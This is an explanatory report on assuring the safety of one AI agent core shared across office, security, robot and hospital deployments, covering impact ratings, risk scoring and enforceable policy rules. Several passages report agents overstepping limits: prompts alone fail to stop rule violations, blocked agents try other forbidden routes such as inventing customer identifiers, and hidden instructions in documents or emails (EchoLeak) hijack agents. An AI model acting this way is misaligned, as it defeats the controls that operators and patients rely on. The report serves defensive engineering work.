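# Safety assurance for one AI agent core used in cybersecurity, robotics, enterprise and healthcare

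## One agent core, several domains: the parts and the problem

An AI agent is software that works towards a goal over many steps. It takes in information, decides what to do next, acts through other software or machinery, and uses the result to decide again. For example, an agent might read a fault report, run tests, change a setting and check whether the fault has gone. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense.

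Companies now put the same general-purpose agents to work in office software, computer security, robots and hospitals. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that such a system is safe enough for a stated use. This gets harder when one agent serves several uses, because the result of a wrong action can range from a misfiled invoice to an injured patient.

### The parts of an agent

An agent has five main parts: a model, a loop, a memory, a set of tools and a set of permissions.

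The model is a large language model, a neural network that has learned from vast amounts of text, and often images, to produce a fitting response to its input. On its own, it can only produce output. The loop is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of four stages in which the agent observes the state of its environment, reasons about it, acts, and updates its memory, repeating them until it meets a stopping condition. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists five stages (perceive, plan, act, reflect, learn) because it separates checking a result from using that result to change future behaviour.

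Memory holds working notes on the current task and, in many agents, a longer record of earlier tasks. Tools let the agent act, for example by querying a database, running code or moving a robot's hand. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and other software carries it out. The tool boundary is the interface where these requests become actions on real systems. Permissions determine which tools the agent may use, with whose credentials and within what limits. The usual principle is least privilege, meaning the agent gets no more access than the task needs.

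The loop and the tools make agents riskier than chatbots. Al-Refai and colleagues point out that errors can build up from one round to the next and that some actions have irreversible effects. Qi and colleagues give the example of a hostile instruction hidden in a document, which may cause a chatbot to produce misleading text but may cause an agent with tools to run unauthorised code or leak data.

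For assurance, the useful division is between the parts that all domains share and the parts specific to one. The agent core, which is shared, is the language model plus the general software that runs it in a loop. The domain layer is everything outside the core that is specific to one domain: rules, tools, credentials, limits and the people who approve actions. Memory belongs partly to both, because the mechanism for storing notes is general, but the notes may be a patient's history or a map of a company's network.

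### One request, from alert to action

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) follows one alert through a hypothetical agent that looks after the electric power systems of a fleet of autonomous service vehicles.

1. A vehicle reports overheating, and a goal manager turns the alert into a diagnosis task.
2. The planner, typically a language model, suggests a cause: recent fast charging in hot weather has unbalanced the battery cells. It proposes to fetch detailed thermal maps, run a simulation of the vehicle and, if the predicted risk is too high, switch the vehicle to reduced power and ask the operator to plan a service stop.
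3. A verifier compares the suggested cause with known failure modes, and the proposed tool calls with the rules.
4. A tool router writes out each call in full. An execution gateway checks the values and runs the simulation in a sandbox, a closed environment from which mistakes cannot reach the vehicle.
5. If the predicted risk exceeds the configured limit, a safety supervisor authorises the reduced-power mode, which is reversible, and raises a priority ticket. If any check fails, the supervisor halts the process and passes the case to a person with a short explanation.

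Every step leaves a log entry, so an investigator can replay the episode later.

The core includes the planner, the loop around it and the general memory machinery. The domain layer includes the thermal maps, the simulated vehicle, the risk limit and the operator who receives the ticket. The gateway is at the tool boundary. A hospital could use much the same gateway software but would need different values for it to check against.

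### The same models in four domains

The laboratories' product pages show that they already share components across domains. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) describes a link between ChatGPT for Healthcare and Epic, a system for electronic patient records. Under a suitable privacy agreement, staff in the same workspace can use ChatGPT Work, an agent that prepares reports, analyses and plans, and Codex, an agent that writes software. OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists the company's frontier models and "the Codex harness" among the components of its cyber defence products. A harness is the software that runs a model in its loop.

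Anthropic similarly presented Claude for Healthcare in January 2026 as additions to its general model: connectors to outside databases, and "skills", which are packaged instructions for particular jobs. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026) describes a product that uses Claude Opus 4.7, then the company's most powerful generally available model, to scan code for vulnerabilities and propose patches.

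Google announced a clinical product and a robot model on the same day, 10 November 2026. *Google Cloud debuts Gemini for healthcare* (Hughes, 2026) describes the clinical product as a version of the company's AI agent that connects to health records and insurance claims systems, so far only in preview. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the robot model, a vision-language-action model that takes in images and instructions and produces robot movements.

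General language models can also control robots without any such specialised version. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which models running in coding-agent harnesses controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of the 100 episodes and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks general language models first and second in its index of robot-control systems, ahead of every system designed only for robots.

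"The same core" can mean an unmodified general model or a variant of one. Claude Security runs an unmodified general model. Other products use a variant, such as GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI developed to find and patch software flaws. OpenAI says it keeps the general abilities of GPT-5.5. Evidence about the general model applies to a variant only to the extent that the extra development left the relevant behaviour unchanged, which someone has to check.

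The domain layers, by contrast, have little in common.

| Domain | What the core can reach | Limits and human checks | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | SharePoint, Google Drive, Salesforce, Slack | The organisation's existing permissions; staff review the output | OpenAI |
| Cybersecurity | Code, tests, patching workflows | Verification of the user, limits on scope; people review consequential changes | OpenAI |
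| Robotics | Camera images, joint and hand movements | A simulator, so that failures hurt nobody | Artificial Analysis |
| Healthcare | Medicare coverage rules, diagnosis codes, patient records | The agent proposes a decision on a treatment request; the insurer reviews it | Anthropic |

### Hazard, risk, safety and security

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a robot arm within reach of a worker or an account with permission to delete a live database. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Al-Refai and colleagues use the common engineering definition of safety, which is freedom from unacceptable risk. A safe system by this definition still carries some risk, and somebody has to decide how much is acceptable and answer for that decision. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

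A system can cause harm even when every component works as designed. Al-Refai and colleagues draw on a concept from the car industry, "safety of the intended functionality", which covers hazards that arise in this way because a system's abilities or specification fall short. Hazards from language models are usually of this kind. For example, a model that misreads a laboratory result has not malfunctioned in the way a burnt-out sensor has.

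Security is protection against deliberate attempts to misuse or subvert a system. An agent can be safe in normal use but insecure, or secure but unsafe, as when it confuses two patients with similar names without any attacker being involved. Safety and security overlap more in agents than in most software because an attack can arrive as ordinary text. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. The same kind of flaw would be a safety hazard in an agent that controlled an infusion pump.

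### Why neither one assessment nor four will do

Safety depends on the whole system and its setting, so testing the core alone reveals little about whether a given deployment is safe. Robot tests show this most clearly. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave the same language models several ways to control the same machines. When the models had to steer a robot arm directly, the best completed 5.5 per cent of a set of kitchen tasks, and many completed none. They did far better when they could supervise a pretrained controller, a separate neural network that handles the movements. Berman and colleagues conclude that the choice of machine and control method affects the result as much as the choice of model.

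The speed required also depends on the setting. The same researchers estimate that a controller must issue about 83 commands a second to balance a legged robot in real time, and in July 2026 the models managed roughly one every three to five seconds. That delay rules the models out for balancing a robot, but hardly anyone would notice it in the review of an insurance request.

An average over many tasks can mislead even within one domain. In Artificial Analysis' test, GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect on the toy piano, the abacus and the conveyor, but no model got any laundry into the washing machine. Healthcare has a similar gap. Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's health lead, says AI can already help with administrative work but that acting for patients requires more complete records and stronger validation (Deans, 2026, *Anthropic’s health lead puts paperwork ahead of autonomous care decisions*).

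Good results need the same caution. According to OpenAI, physicians who assessed ChatGPT's work with connected patient records rated 99.1 per cent of responses safe, across 4,363 ratings and 27 clinical uses. That is substantial evidence about summaries and reviews that a clinician will read, but not about an agent that changes prescriptions by itself. Roughly 40 ratings did not judge the response safe, and how much those matter depends on whether a person reads the response before it affects the patient.

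Starting from nothing in each domain repeats work. Al-Refai and colleagues surveyed agents in power systems, in vehicles and robots, in high-performance computing and in communication networks, and found the same gaps described in different terms: no safety guarantees that hold when conditions change, no standard tests of trustworthiness, little monitoring during operation and weak human oversight. They conclude that the four fields face the same problem. The survey did not cover hospitals or office software, but it is reasonable to infer that they share the gaps that originate in the model and the loop. One team can study how the model responds to hostile text, when the loop stops and what the log records, and share the results with every domain. A flaw in any of these would also affect every domain at once.

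Nowaczyk goes further, claiming that the vehicle agent's design would suit data centres, industrial robots or clinical decision support with minor changes: "swap the tools, adjust the policies, retain the architectural guarantees". The vehicle example makes this look easier than it is, because the agent's one physical action is reversible and its fallback, doing nothing and calling a person, does little harm. A two-legged robot that freezes in mid-step may fall on someone, and a patient may get worse while the case waits for a doctor. The architecture can be reused across domains, but the assumption that stopping is safe has to be re-examined in each.

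Assuring a shared core therefore largely means sorting claims into three groups: those that hold wherever the core runs, those that hold only if the domain layer meets certain conditions, and those that each domain must establish for itself. Engineers record such conditions as an operational design domain, the conditions under which a system should work and for which they have assured it. A claim about the core is useful to a hospital or a factory only if it comes with these conditions.

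### Where a rule can live

Suppose a hospital wants its agent never to change a prescription without a doctor's approval. There are three places to put that rule.

- **Training:** the developer shapes the model so that it tends to follow the rule, and the tendency then goes with the model into every domain.
- **Prompt:** the hospital writes the rule into the instructions that the model reads while it works, much as Anthropic's skill for reviewing treatment requests is a template that each organisation adapts to its own policies.
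- **External check:** software at the tool boundary inspects each requested action and refuses any prescription change that lacks an approval, whatever the model has written.

Training and prompts affect what the model is likely to ask for. If every route to the prescription system passes through an external check, that check determines which requests can take effect. It can confirm that a doctor approved a change, but not that the summary the doctor relied on was correct. A serious deployment will use training, prompts and an external check.

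Rules trained into a model are the hardest to fit to several domains at once. A general model that refuses to discuss attacks on software protects the public but also hinders the people who defend software. OpenAI's *Frontier intelligence for cybersecurity* describes one response, in which approved defenders get general-purpose models with fewer unnecessary refusals, while specialised models for work such as developing exploits come with additional verification and access controls. This moves part of the protection from the model's behaviour to decisions about who may use it.

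### The order of the work

Each step below depends on the results of the previous step, and a new version of the core can require a team to return to any step.

1. Rate what a wrong action can do in each domain: how severe, fast, widespread and reversible the harm would be.
2. Write the domain's rules precisely enough for someone to check whether an action complies.
3. Enforce those rules outside the agent with a policy engine, the software that compares each requested action with them.
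4. Add the protections peculiar to the domain: control of identities and privileges in business and security work, limits on motion for robots, clinical oversight and medical device law in healthcare.
5. Test the core and the complete system, and establish which results carry over from one domain to another.
6. Assemble the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its stated use and setting.
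7. Obtain whatever certificates the domain requires, and find out what they cover.
8. Watch the system in use, reassess it when the core changes, and be ready to withdraw the core from every domain that depends on it.

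## Rating what a wrong action can do in each domain

An impact profile rates the harm that an agent's wrong actions could do in a given domain. A team uses it to decide what the agent may do alone, what needs a person's approval, and how much evidence to demand first. The profile has to rate each action separately, because the same agent may have one tool that reads a calendar and another that shuts down a machine.

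### The rating procedure

1. List every tool the agent has and every kind of resource the tool can touch. A tool that isolates devices from a network gets one line for laptops and another for hospital pumps.
2. For each line, work out how the action could go wrong. The agent might pick the wrong device, act too late, stop halfway or fail to act at all.
3. Rate the harm from each mistake: how severe it is, whether anyone can reverse it, how quickly it happens, how many people or systems it affects, and how likely someone is to notice in time.
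4. Decide how much autonomy the agent gets for that action, going by the worst ratings and not the average.
5. Decide what evidence the team must have before it switches the action on.

Engineers already have prompts for the second step. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe HAZOP, a method in which analysts take each output of a system and ask what would happen if it were late, wrong or absent. For AI, they suggest extra prompts, such as whether the output is a lie or biased.

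The ratings should assume that no safeguards exist yet. Otherwise, for example, a hospital could rate prescription changes as minor because a doctor approves each one, and a manager could later cite that rating as a reason to drop the approval. IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, makes this assumption in its guidance on machinery. *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), gives similar advice for software.

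Likelihood is harder to rate than harm. Engineers can use past records to estimate how often a valve or relay will fail, but IMDRF notes that experts have no agreed method for estimating this for software. It suggests setting the probability of software failure to 1 and estimating the likelihood of harm from other factors, such as whether a nurse would be in the room. The same approach suits a language model, especially where an attacker can choose the input that triggers the mistake.

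IMDRF distinguishes four degrees of autonomy. Software may act independently, or act alone only in selected cases, for example by clearing normal scans and passing abnormal ones to a clinician. It may also act under the supervision of someone who can stop it, or only give advice. Supervision protects people only if the supervisor can notice a mistake and react before it causes harm. An action that does damage within a second therefore needs prior approval or an automatic limit, even if the damage is moderate.

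Severity also determines how rare a mistake has to be. Bloomfield and Rushby call assurance weak if it supports a failure rate of around one in a thousand, modest at one in a million and strong at one in a billion, which is roughly what airliners need per hour of flight. They describe these figures as speculative and say that analysis is still needed to place AI applications on the scale. The number of copies in use matters too. If an agent makes 100 requests a day and one in a million goes badly wrong, it will have an accident about once every 27 years. Ten thousand such agents would have about one a day between them. The section on testing covers how many tests it takes to support such a rate.

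### The schemes each sector already uses

US federal agencies rate information systems under a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199* (2004) has three impact levels:

- Low impact means minor damage, with the organisation still able to do its main work.
- Moderate impact means significant damage or injury, but no deaths or life-threatening injuries.
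- High impact covers deaths and life-threatening injuries, major financial loss, or the loss of one of the organisation's primary functions.

An agency gives separate ratings for confidentiality (nobody reads what they should not), integrity (nobody wrongly changes anything) and availability (the system works when people need it). For each, the system gets the highest rating of any information it holds. In NIST's example, a purchasing system holds routine paperwork, which rates low on all three, and sensitive contract information, which rates moderate for confidentiality and integrity. The system therefore rates moderate on both. By the same logic, an agent's credentials should have the same rating as the most sensitive system they give access to.

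Industrial engineers use the safety integrity levels (SILs) in the international standard IEC 61508 to specify how reliably a protective function, such as closing a valve when pressure gets too high, must work. The table combines the targets per use from The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) with the hourly targets that PR electronics, a maker of industrial signal equipment, lists for functions in frequent or continuous use.

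| Level | Chance of failure each time the function is needed | Factor by which it reduces risk | Dangerous failures per hour, in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

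The per-use targets are for functions that a plant needs less than once a year. A check on an agent's requests may have to stop something dangerous far more often. If the agent makes ten dangerous requests a day, a check that fails one time in a thousand will let one through about every hundred days. A SIL for such a check should come from the hourly column.

A worked example from the 61508 Association shows what these numbers measure. A protective system has three pressure sensors, a pair of processors and two shut-off valves. The basic calculation gives a risk reduction of 777. Allowing for yearly tests that miss some faults lowers it to 295, which is still SIL 2 but less than half the protection. In the basic calculation, the valves account for about four fifths of the failure probability and the computing equipment for less than a fifth of one per cent, because the calculation covers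 random hardware failures, such as a sticking valve, and not design mistakes. ABB, an industrial equipment company, points out in its guide that meeting a SIL also takes evidence about the system's architecture and how well its makers guard against design mistakes.

The table's rates can apply to the relay that stops a motor, but a team has no comparable way to calculate a rate for the agent core because a language model's mistakes are not random hardware failures.

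For machines, the standard ISO 13849 uses performance levels from a (lowest) to e (highest). According to *Determination of Required Performance Level (PLr)*, a page from the sensor manufacturer SICK, the required level depends on how severe the likely injury is (slight and normally reversible, or irreversible or fatal), how often and how long people are exposed to the hazard, and whether avoiding it is possible or scarcely possible. The worst rating on all three leads to level e. Like a SIL, the level applies to each protective function rather than to the whole machine. *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary of the current edition by the German accident insurers (DGUV), notes that the standard does not cover IT security and has no specific requirements for software that uses AI.

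For medical software, IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) sorts products into categories I to IV by the seriousness of the patient's condition and what clinicians use the software's information for. Software that analyses brain images to choose a treatment for acute stroke is in category IV. A calculator that suggests insulin doses before meals is in category II, and a program that stores blood pressure readings for later review is in category I. The categories don't cover software that drives a medical machine, so they cannot be used to rate an agent that controls an infusion pump.

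A company that works in several sectors cannot equate FIPS "high" with SIL 4, performance level e or category IV, because the scales grade different things. FIPS 199 grades the result of a security breach, the medical categories grade how much depends on a piece of information, and SILs and performance levels grade the reliability of a safeguard. A payroll system, for example, could rate "high" for availability without anyone being in physical danger. IMDRF also says that its categories have meaning only relative to one another.

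SILs and performance levels are the exception, since both can be based on dangerous failures per hour. DGUV explains how designers can combine parts rated under either system. For other ratings, a team should use each sector's rating only for its own purpose and compare domains with the five questions in step 3.

### One instruction, four devices

Suppose monitoring software reports that a device is behaving abnormally and instructs the core to contain it. Containing an office computer normally means cutting its network connection, but containing a machine could mean stopping its movement or cutting its power, and the agent has to choose which. The illustrative ratings below assume that the alarm is false, the agent cuts the device off in the bluntest way, and no safeguards exist.

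| Device | Harm from cutting it off | Speed and reach | Can anyone undo it? | Will someone notice in time? | What the agent may do alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | One person loses some working time | Minutes; one person | Yes, by reconnecting it | Yes, the user will call support | Disconnect it and tell the user |
| Company login server | Staff cannot get into most systems | Seconds; the whole organisation and perhaps its customers | Access yes, missed work no | Only once the disruption has begun | Collect evidence and call the person on duty |
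| Robot carrying a load | The load or the robot falls on someone | Under a second; people nearby | No | No | Request the robot's tested stop routine, never cut the power |
| Networked infusion pump | A patient stops getting a drug, which may be fatal | Minutes to hours, depending on the drug; one patient | Perhaps not | Only if an alarm reaches a nurse | Alert the nurse and the equipment team |

Disconnecting the laptop is safe enough that waiting for approval would do more harm than the occasional false alarm. Before letting the agent do this without approval, the security team needs little more than a trial on past alerts and proof that the laptop can be reconnected.

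The login server is harder to rate because doing nothing is also dangerous. An intruder who controls it may be able to get into every system that relies on it, so the team has to rate a late response as well as a mistaken one. If both ratings are high, the team needs to set up a standby server, rehearse the switch to it, and keep someone on call with authority to order the disconnection.

Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a safe failure is a failed train that comes to a halt. A robot holding a heavy load may have no equally safe state. According to DGUV, designers must specify for each safety function the reaction that brings the machine to a safe state, the time allowed for it, and what happens if the energy supply fails. They might add mechanical brakes, or non-return valves that keep a hydraulic cylinder from sinking. A robot with good brakes can lose power without dropping its load,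 but the original rating should stay on file because it explains why the brakes must work. The evidence needed here is mostly about the stop routine and the brakes rather than the language model.

Stopping the pump's drug and disconnecting the pump from the network carry different risks. A pump without a network may go on infusing at its last setting but lose its remote alarms and dose updates. Stopping a drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure can kill within minutes, while a short break in routine fluids may do little harm. But if the pump is delivering too much, leaving it running is dangerous. No default is safe for every patient, and the agent may lack information on which drug is in the pump, so someone at the bedside has to decide.

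Containment is a protective measure, and IFA's checklist includes the question of whether protective measures create new hazards. The instruction to the core doesn't contain these differences between domains, so the domain layer has to supply them. For example, it might give the agent a tool to disconnect laptops but none to cut a robot's power.

### Scoring each request as it arrives

A table covers the actions that a team thought of in advance. Agents can also put together new ones, so some researchers calculate a score for each request at the moment the agent makes it. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, propose such a system for agents that manage cloud computing. The agent has no power to change anything itself. It submits a proposal, which software turns into a structured record of the target, the conditions that must hold and the way to undo the change. A scorer then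 computes:

R = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU

B is the blast radius, the number of resources, services and network zones the action affects. P is any extra privilege the action needs, D is the sensitivity of the data it exposes, I is the cost and difficulty of undoing it, and U is the uncertainty caused by missing or weak evidence. The Greek letters are weights, which engineers set by replaying past incidents and comparing the results with expert judgement. They choose more cautious weights when uncertainty is high.

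The score, the organisation's policy and local legal limits together put the request at one of six levels:

- L0: the agent may only make read-only queries.
- L1: the agent drafts an action, and an operator submits it.
- L2: the agent may take local, reversible actions, such as restarting a service that stores no data, if they pass the written rules.
- L3: actions with moderate reach, such as returning to an older software version, also need approval from a group of automated reviewers.
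- L4: actions with wide reach, such as firewall changes, need people's signatures as well.
- L5: the agent may never do this, for example delete audit logs.

He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 proposed actions, which three engineers had labelled independently, and ran the full set five times. The system chose the same level of checking as the engineers in 96.8 per cent of cases and cut the number of human approvals by 68.2 per cent. Its unsafe admission rate was 0.4 per cent. The prototype ran on a single workstation with simulated targets, so the results show that the method can work but not how often it would fail in a live company.

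The 0.4 per cent is not comparable to a SIL 2 figure, although it falls within the SIL 2 range of one in a thousand to one in a hundred. A SIL is based only on failures that occur when the protection is needed, and this workload included many routine requests.

The formula also needs changes before a factory or hospital could use it. It has no term for injury or for how fast harm occurs, and a sum lets low values offset a high one. With equal weights and ratings from 0 to 10, stopping one patient's pump might rate 1 for blast radius, 0 for privilege, 1 for data, 10 for irreversibility and 3 for uncertainty, an average of 3.0. Restarting a service on a hundred servers might rate 8, 3, 3, 1 and 1, an average of 3.2. The restart would then get the stricter treatment, even though only stopping the pump could kill someone. The design by He and Yu partly guards against this, because a low score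 cannot override the requirements for a given class of action. Where people can get hurt, a team should let the highest single rating set the minimum strictness and use the sum only to raise it.

### Common mistakes in rating

Labels such as "low-risk assistant" rate the agent instead of its actions. He and Yu describe an agent that may restart a simple service under written rules alone, needs human signatures to change a firewall, and may never delete a database. A single label for that agent would either block the restart or allow the firewall change without signatures.

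Rating actions one at a time misses the harm they can do together. In He and Yu's main example, an agent trying to fix an outage changes the network rules, adds servers, replaces passwords, restores an older version of the software and exports logs. Each step is plausible, but together they may expose a private service that once again has an old security flaw, and leak personal data through the logs. Similarly, an agent that needs no approval for a £50 refund could issue 200 of them, at a cost of £10,000. Teams should therefore also rate and limit the total effect that an agent could have in one task or one day.

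Ratings often leave out people who never use the system. Bloomfield and Rushby trace many failures to engineers who drew the system's boundary too narrowly, counting the mechanism and its operators but not the wider setting. They cite Jatho and colleagues, who applied a broader hazard analysis to a machine-learning system that monitors prescription drugs and found previously unrecognised social and organisational hazards. For the login server, the wider setting might include customers who cannot reach their accounts, or patients of a clinic that rents the same service. A useful check is to ask, for every line of the table, who could be harmed without having an account.

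Read-only access can also look safer than it is. He and Yu's lowest level treats queries as advisory, which makes sense for running servers, but in medicine information alone can do harm. The IMDRF categories are meant to grade that harm. IMDRF counts wrong, late or missing data as harm because it makes decisions worse, even when no patient is directly injured. If an agent leaves an allergy out of a record summary, it changes nothing in the hospital's systems, but a doctor may prescribe the wrong drug as a result.

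Even a careful rating depends on knowing which systems are connected. He and Yu acknowledge that their scorer may underestimate risk when dependencies are hidden. For example, if someone starts using an office laptop to run the pharmacy's label printer, an agent relying on last year's inventory will still disconnect the laptop without asking. People who connect new equipment must therefore be required to report it, and someone must redo the rating before the agent next acts on that device.

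## Writing domain rules that can be checked

Once a team has rated the agent's actions, it has to write limits for them that are precise enough that two people with the same record of the agent's actions would agree on whether it complied. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) calls such requirements verifiable. One example is a rule that an airline's agent may not cancel a trip once the passenger has flown part of it, which can be checked against the airline's record of who flew. An instruction to refuse "anything unsafe" is not verifiable, because nobody has defined unsafe.

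### From a sentence to a rule

Suppose a hospital's manual contains the sentence "Confirm the patient's identity before entering an order." Before a machine can apply it, someone has to do four things:

1. Name the action. Here it is any request to the tool that creates orders in the patient record.
2. List the facts needed to decide: which patient the order is for, whether the agent showed the user that patient's name and date of birth, and whether the user then confirmed them.
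3. Give each fact a source, such as the order itself or the log of the conversation.
4. Decide what happens when a fact is missing.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) includes rules for a hospital agent, written in Cedar, a language for access rules. The rules start by allowing everything and then forbid particular actions. One rule refuses an order unless the log shows that the patient was confirmed, and another refuses an order if the log shows no confirmation. The two rules agree when there is a log, but without one, the "unless" rule refuses the order and the "if" rule lets it through.

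The source of a fact matters just as much. Another rule in the same set allows access to records only when the stated purpose is "patient care". The agent fills in that field itself, so the rule can't confirm that the stated purpose is the real one.

A sound rule can also fail because of a wrong fact. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a trial at a Vietnamese bank, where an agent screened new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. The agent processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches because a misconfigured step had dropped the accents from Vietnamese names.

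### A rule that works: disconnecting a laptop

The agent in the "contain it" example may disconnect an office laptop by itself, but an outdated inventory could hide a clinical use, such as running the pharmacy's label printer. A rule that allows for this might look as follows in simplified Cedar:

```
permit (agent, disconnect, device)
when {
  device.kind == "office laptop" &&
  device.clinicalUse == false &&
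  device.hoursSinceInventoryCheck <= 24 &&
  agent.disconnectionsThisHour < 5
};
```

Cedar denies any request that no rule permits. If this is the only rule that permits disconnection, a device that fails any of the four conditions stays connected until a person decides whether to disconnect it.

| Fact | Source | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of device | Equipment inventory | Refuse and call the person on duty |
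| Clinical use | Declaration by each department | Assume clinical use and refuse |
| Hours since the last inventory check | Inventory log | Refuse and request a new check |
| Disconnections this hour | Counter at the tool boundary | Refuse and call the person on duty |

The agent supplies none of these facts. The counter caps the total effect of many small actions. The security team has to choose and justify the values 24 and five.

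The agent must also tell the user, which is a duty rather than a permission and so needs another kind of rule. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) works with a US government standard that has a separate form for duties, called obligations. An obligation pairs an event with a response that the system must carry out. Here, software would message the user as soon as the laptop went offline, without relying on the agent to do it.

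Tuan and Sanyal test each regulation with at least one case where the agent should apply it and one where the agent should detect a violation, and add cases just above and below any numerical threshold. The laptop rules would be tested with inventory checks 23 and 25 hours old, and with a fifth and a sixth disconnection within the hour. Such tests find mistakes in existing rules but don't reveal missing ones. When Tuan and Sanyal generated test cases from structured descriptions of regulations, the cases covered only 48.3 per cent of 125 requirements taken from the original legal sources.

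### A rule that resists: proportionate containment

Suppose the same security manual requires containment to be "proportionate to the threat", and the device is an infusion pump. The action is clear enough, but judging whether it is proportionate would require facts such as which drug the pump is delivering, how much the patient depends on it, how likely the alarm is to be false, and how soon a nurse can get there. Software could look up the drug if the pump reports it. But no database records whether stopping the pump would be proportionate, and two competent clinicians might disagree.

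The team can replace the sentence with a stricter or a narrower rule. The stricter rule gives the agent no tool for stopping a pump. It is easy to check, but it rules out the rare case in which stopping the pump at once would save the patient. The narrower rule lets the agent submit a stop request only if a nurse assigned to that patient has confirmed it at the bedside in the past two minutes. Software can check the nurse's assignment, the location and the time, while the nurse judges whether stopping the pump is proportionate.

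Hong and colleagues give a similar example from customer service, where an agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Software could enforce a checkable version of this rule by blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", but that would turn away a customer who wrote "I want my money back". Whoever owns the rule decides whether that is acceptable.

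### How much can fixed logic enforce?

Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied this in three parts. They began with benchmarks, the test suites researchers use to compare agents. From 553 candidate papers, they selected 80 benchmarks of agent safety or security and read the requirements in each.

Of the 80 benchmarks, 61 per cent had no stated requirements and another 24 per cent had only broad goals, so 85 per cent had nothing an engineer could verify. Seven benchmarks, or 9 per cent, had verifiable requirements, and the rest were unclear. Five benchmarks had rules that applied across tasks, all of them among the 25 for agents with a narrow job and a fixed set of tools. In one of the other 20, a test for sales software, the correct response is to refuse a question as a breach of privacy in one task and to answer a nearly identical question in another.

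For the second part, the researchers took the requirements of three test suites and judged whether fixed logic could enforce each one. They considered six kinds of check:

- testing the values in a tool call;
- requiring output in a fixed format;
- requiring one step before another;
- tracking where information goes;
- having ordinary code, and not the model, ask the user to confirm;
- replacing the agent's own wording with a template.

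| Test suite | Enforceable requirements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, customer service | 42 of 51 | 82% |
| CAR-bench, in-car assistant | 17 of 18 | 94% |
| MedAgentBench, patient records | 34 of 57 | 60% |
| All three | 93 of 126 | 74% |

Simple checks were enough for 95 per cent of the enforceable requirements. Only five requirements, all medical, needed control over the order of steps or the flow of information. The medical figures are the least reliable because MedAgentBench had no safety policy. The researchers had GPT-5.2 draft one and added requirements from an automated hazard analysis, so no hospital has confirmed that these are the rules it would want.

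The third part measured what happens when the rules are only in the prompt. Agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-5 attempted the tasks in two kinds of run, one where the checks blocked violations and one where they only recorded them.

| Tasks and model | Tasks with a violation, rules only in the prompt | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 airline tasks, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
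| 50 airline tasks, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| 100 in-car tasks, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| 300 patient-record tasks, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| 50 patient-record tasks with a hostile user, GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

When the medical agent had to write its own web requests instead of using purpose-built tools, violations rose to 39 per cent of ordinary tasks and 78 per cent of hostile ones. Across the whole study, violation rates without the checks ranged from 20 to 78 per cent. With the checks switched on, violations of these requirements fell to zero, because the checks are designed to reject every request that breaks them.

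The checks did not reduce success in any comparison, although only the in-car and patient-record gains in the table were statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that clearly explaining a refusal helps the agent find a permitted way to finish the task.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, includes one with a contrary result. Checks stopped up to 94 per cent of forbidden actions by agents running on two open-weight models, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents tried other forbidden routes, such as inventing customer identifiers. Nobody has replicated these figures, but they are a reason to measure task success again for each core and each set of rules.

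OpenAI has released GPT-6 models since the two tested here, GPT-4o and GPT-5. Violations on the airline tasks fell from 52 per cent with GPT-4o to 20 per cent with GPT-5, so a current model would probably break fewer rules. The share of requirements that fixed logic can enforce doesn't depend on the model.

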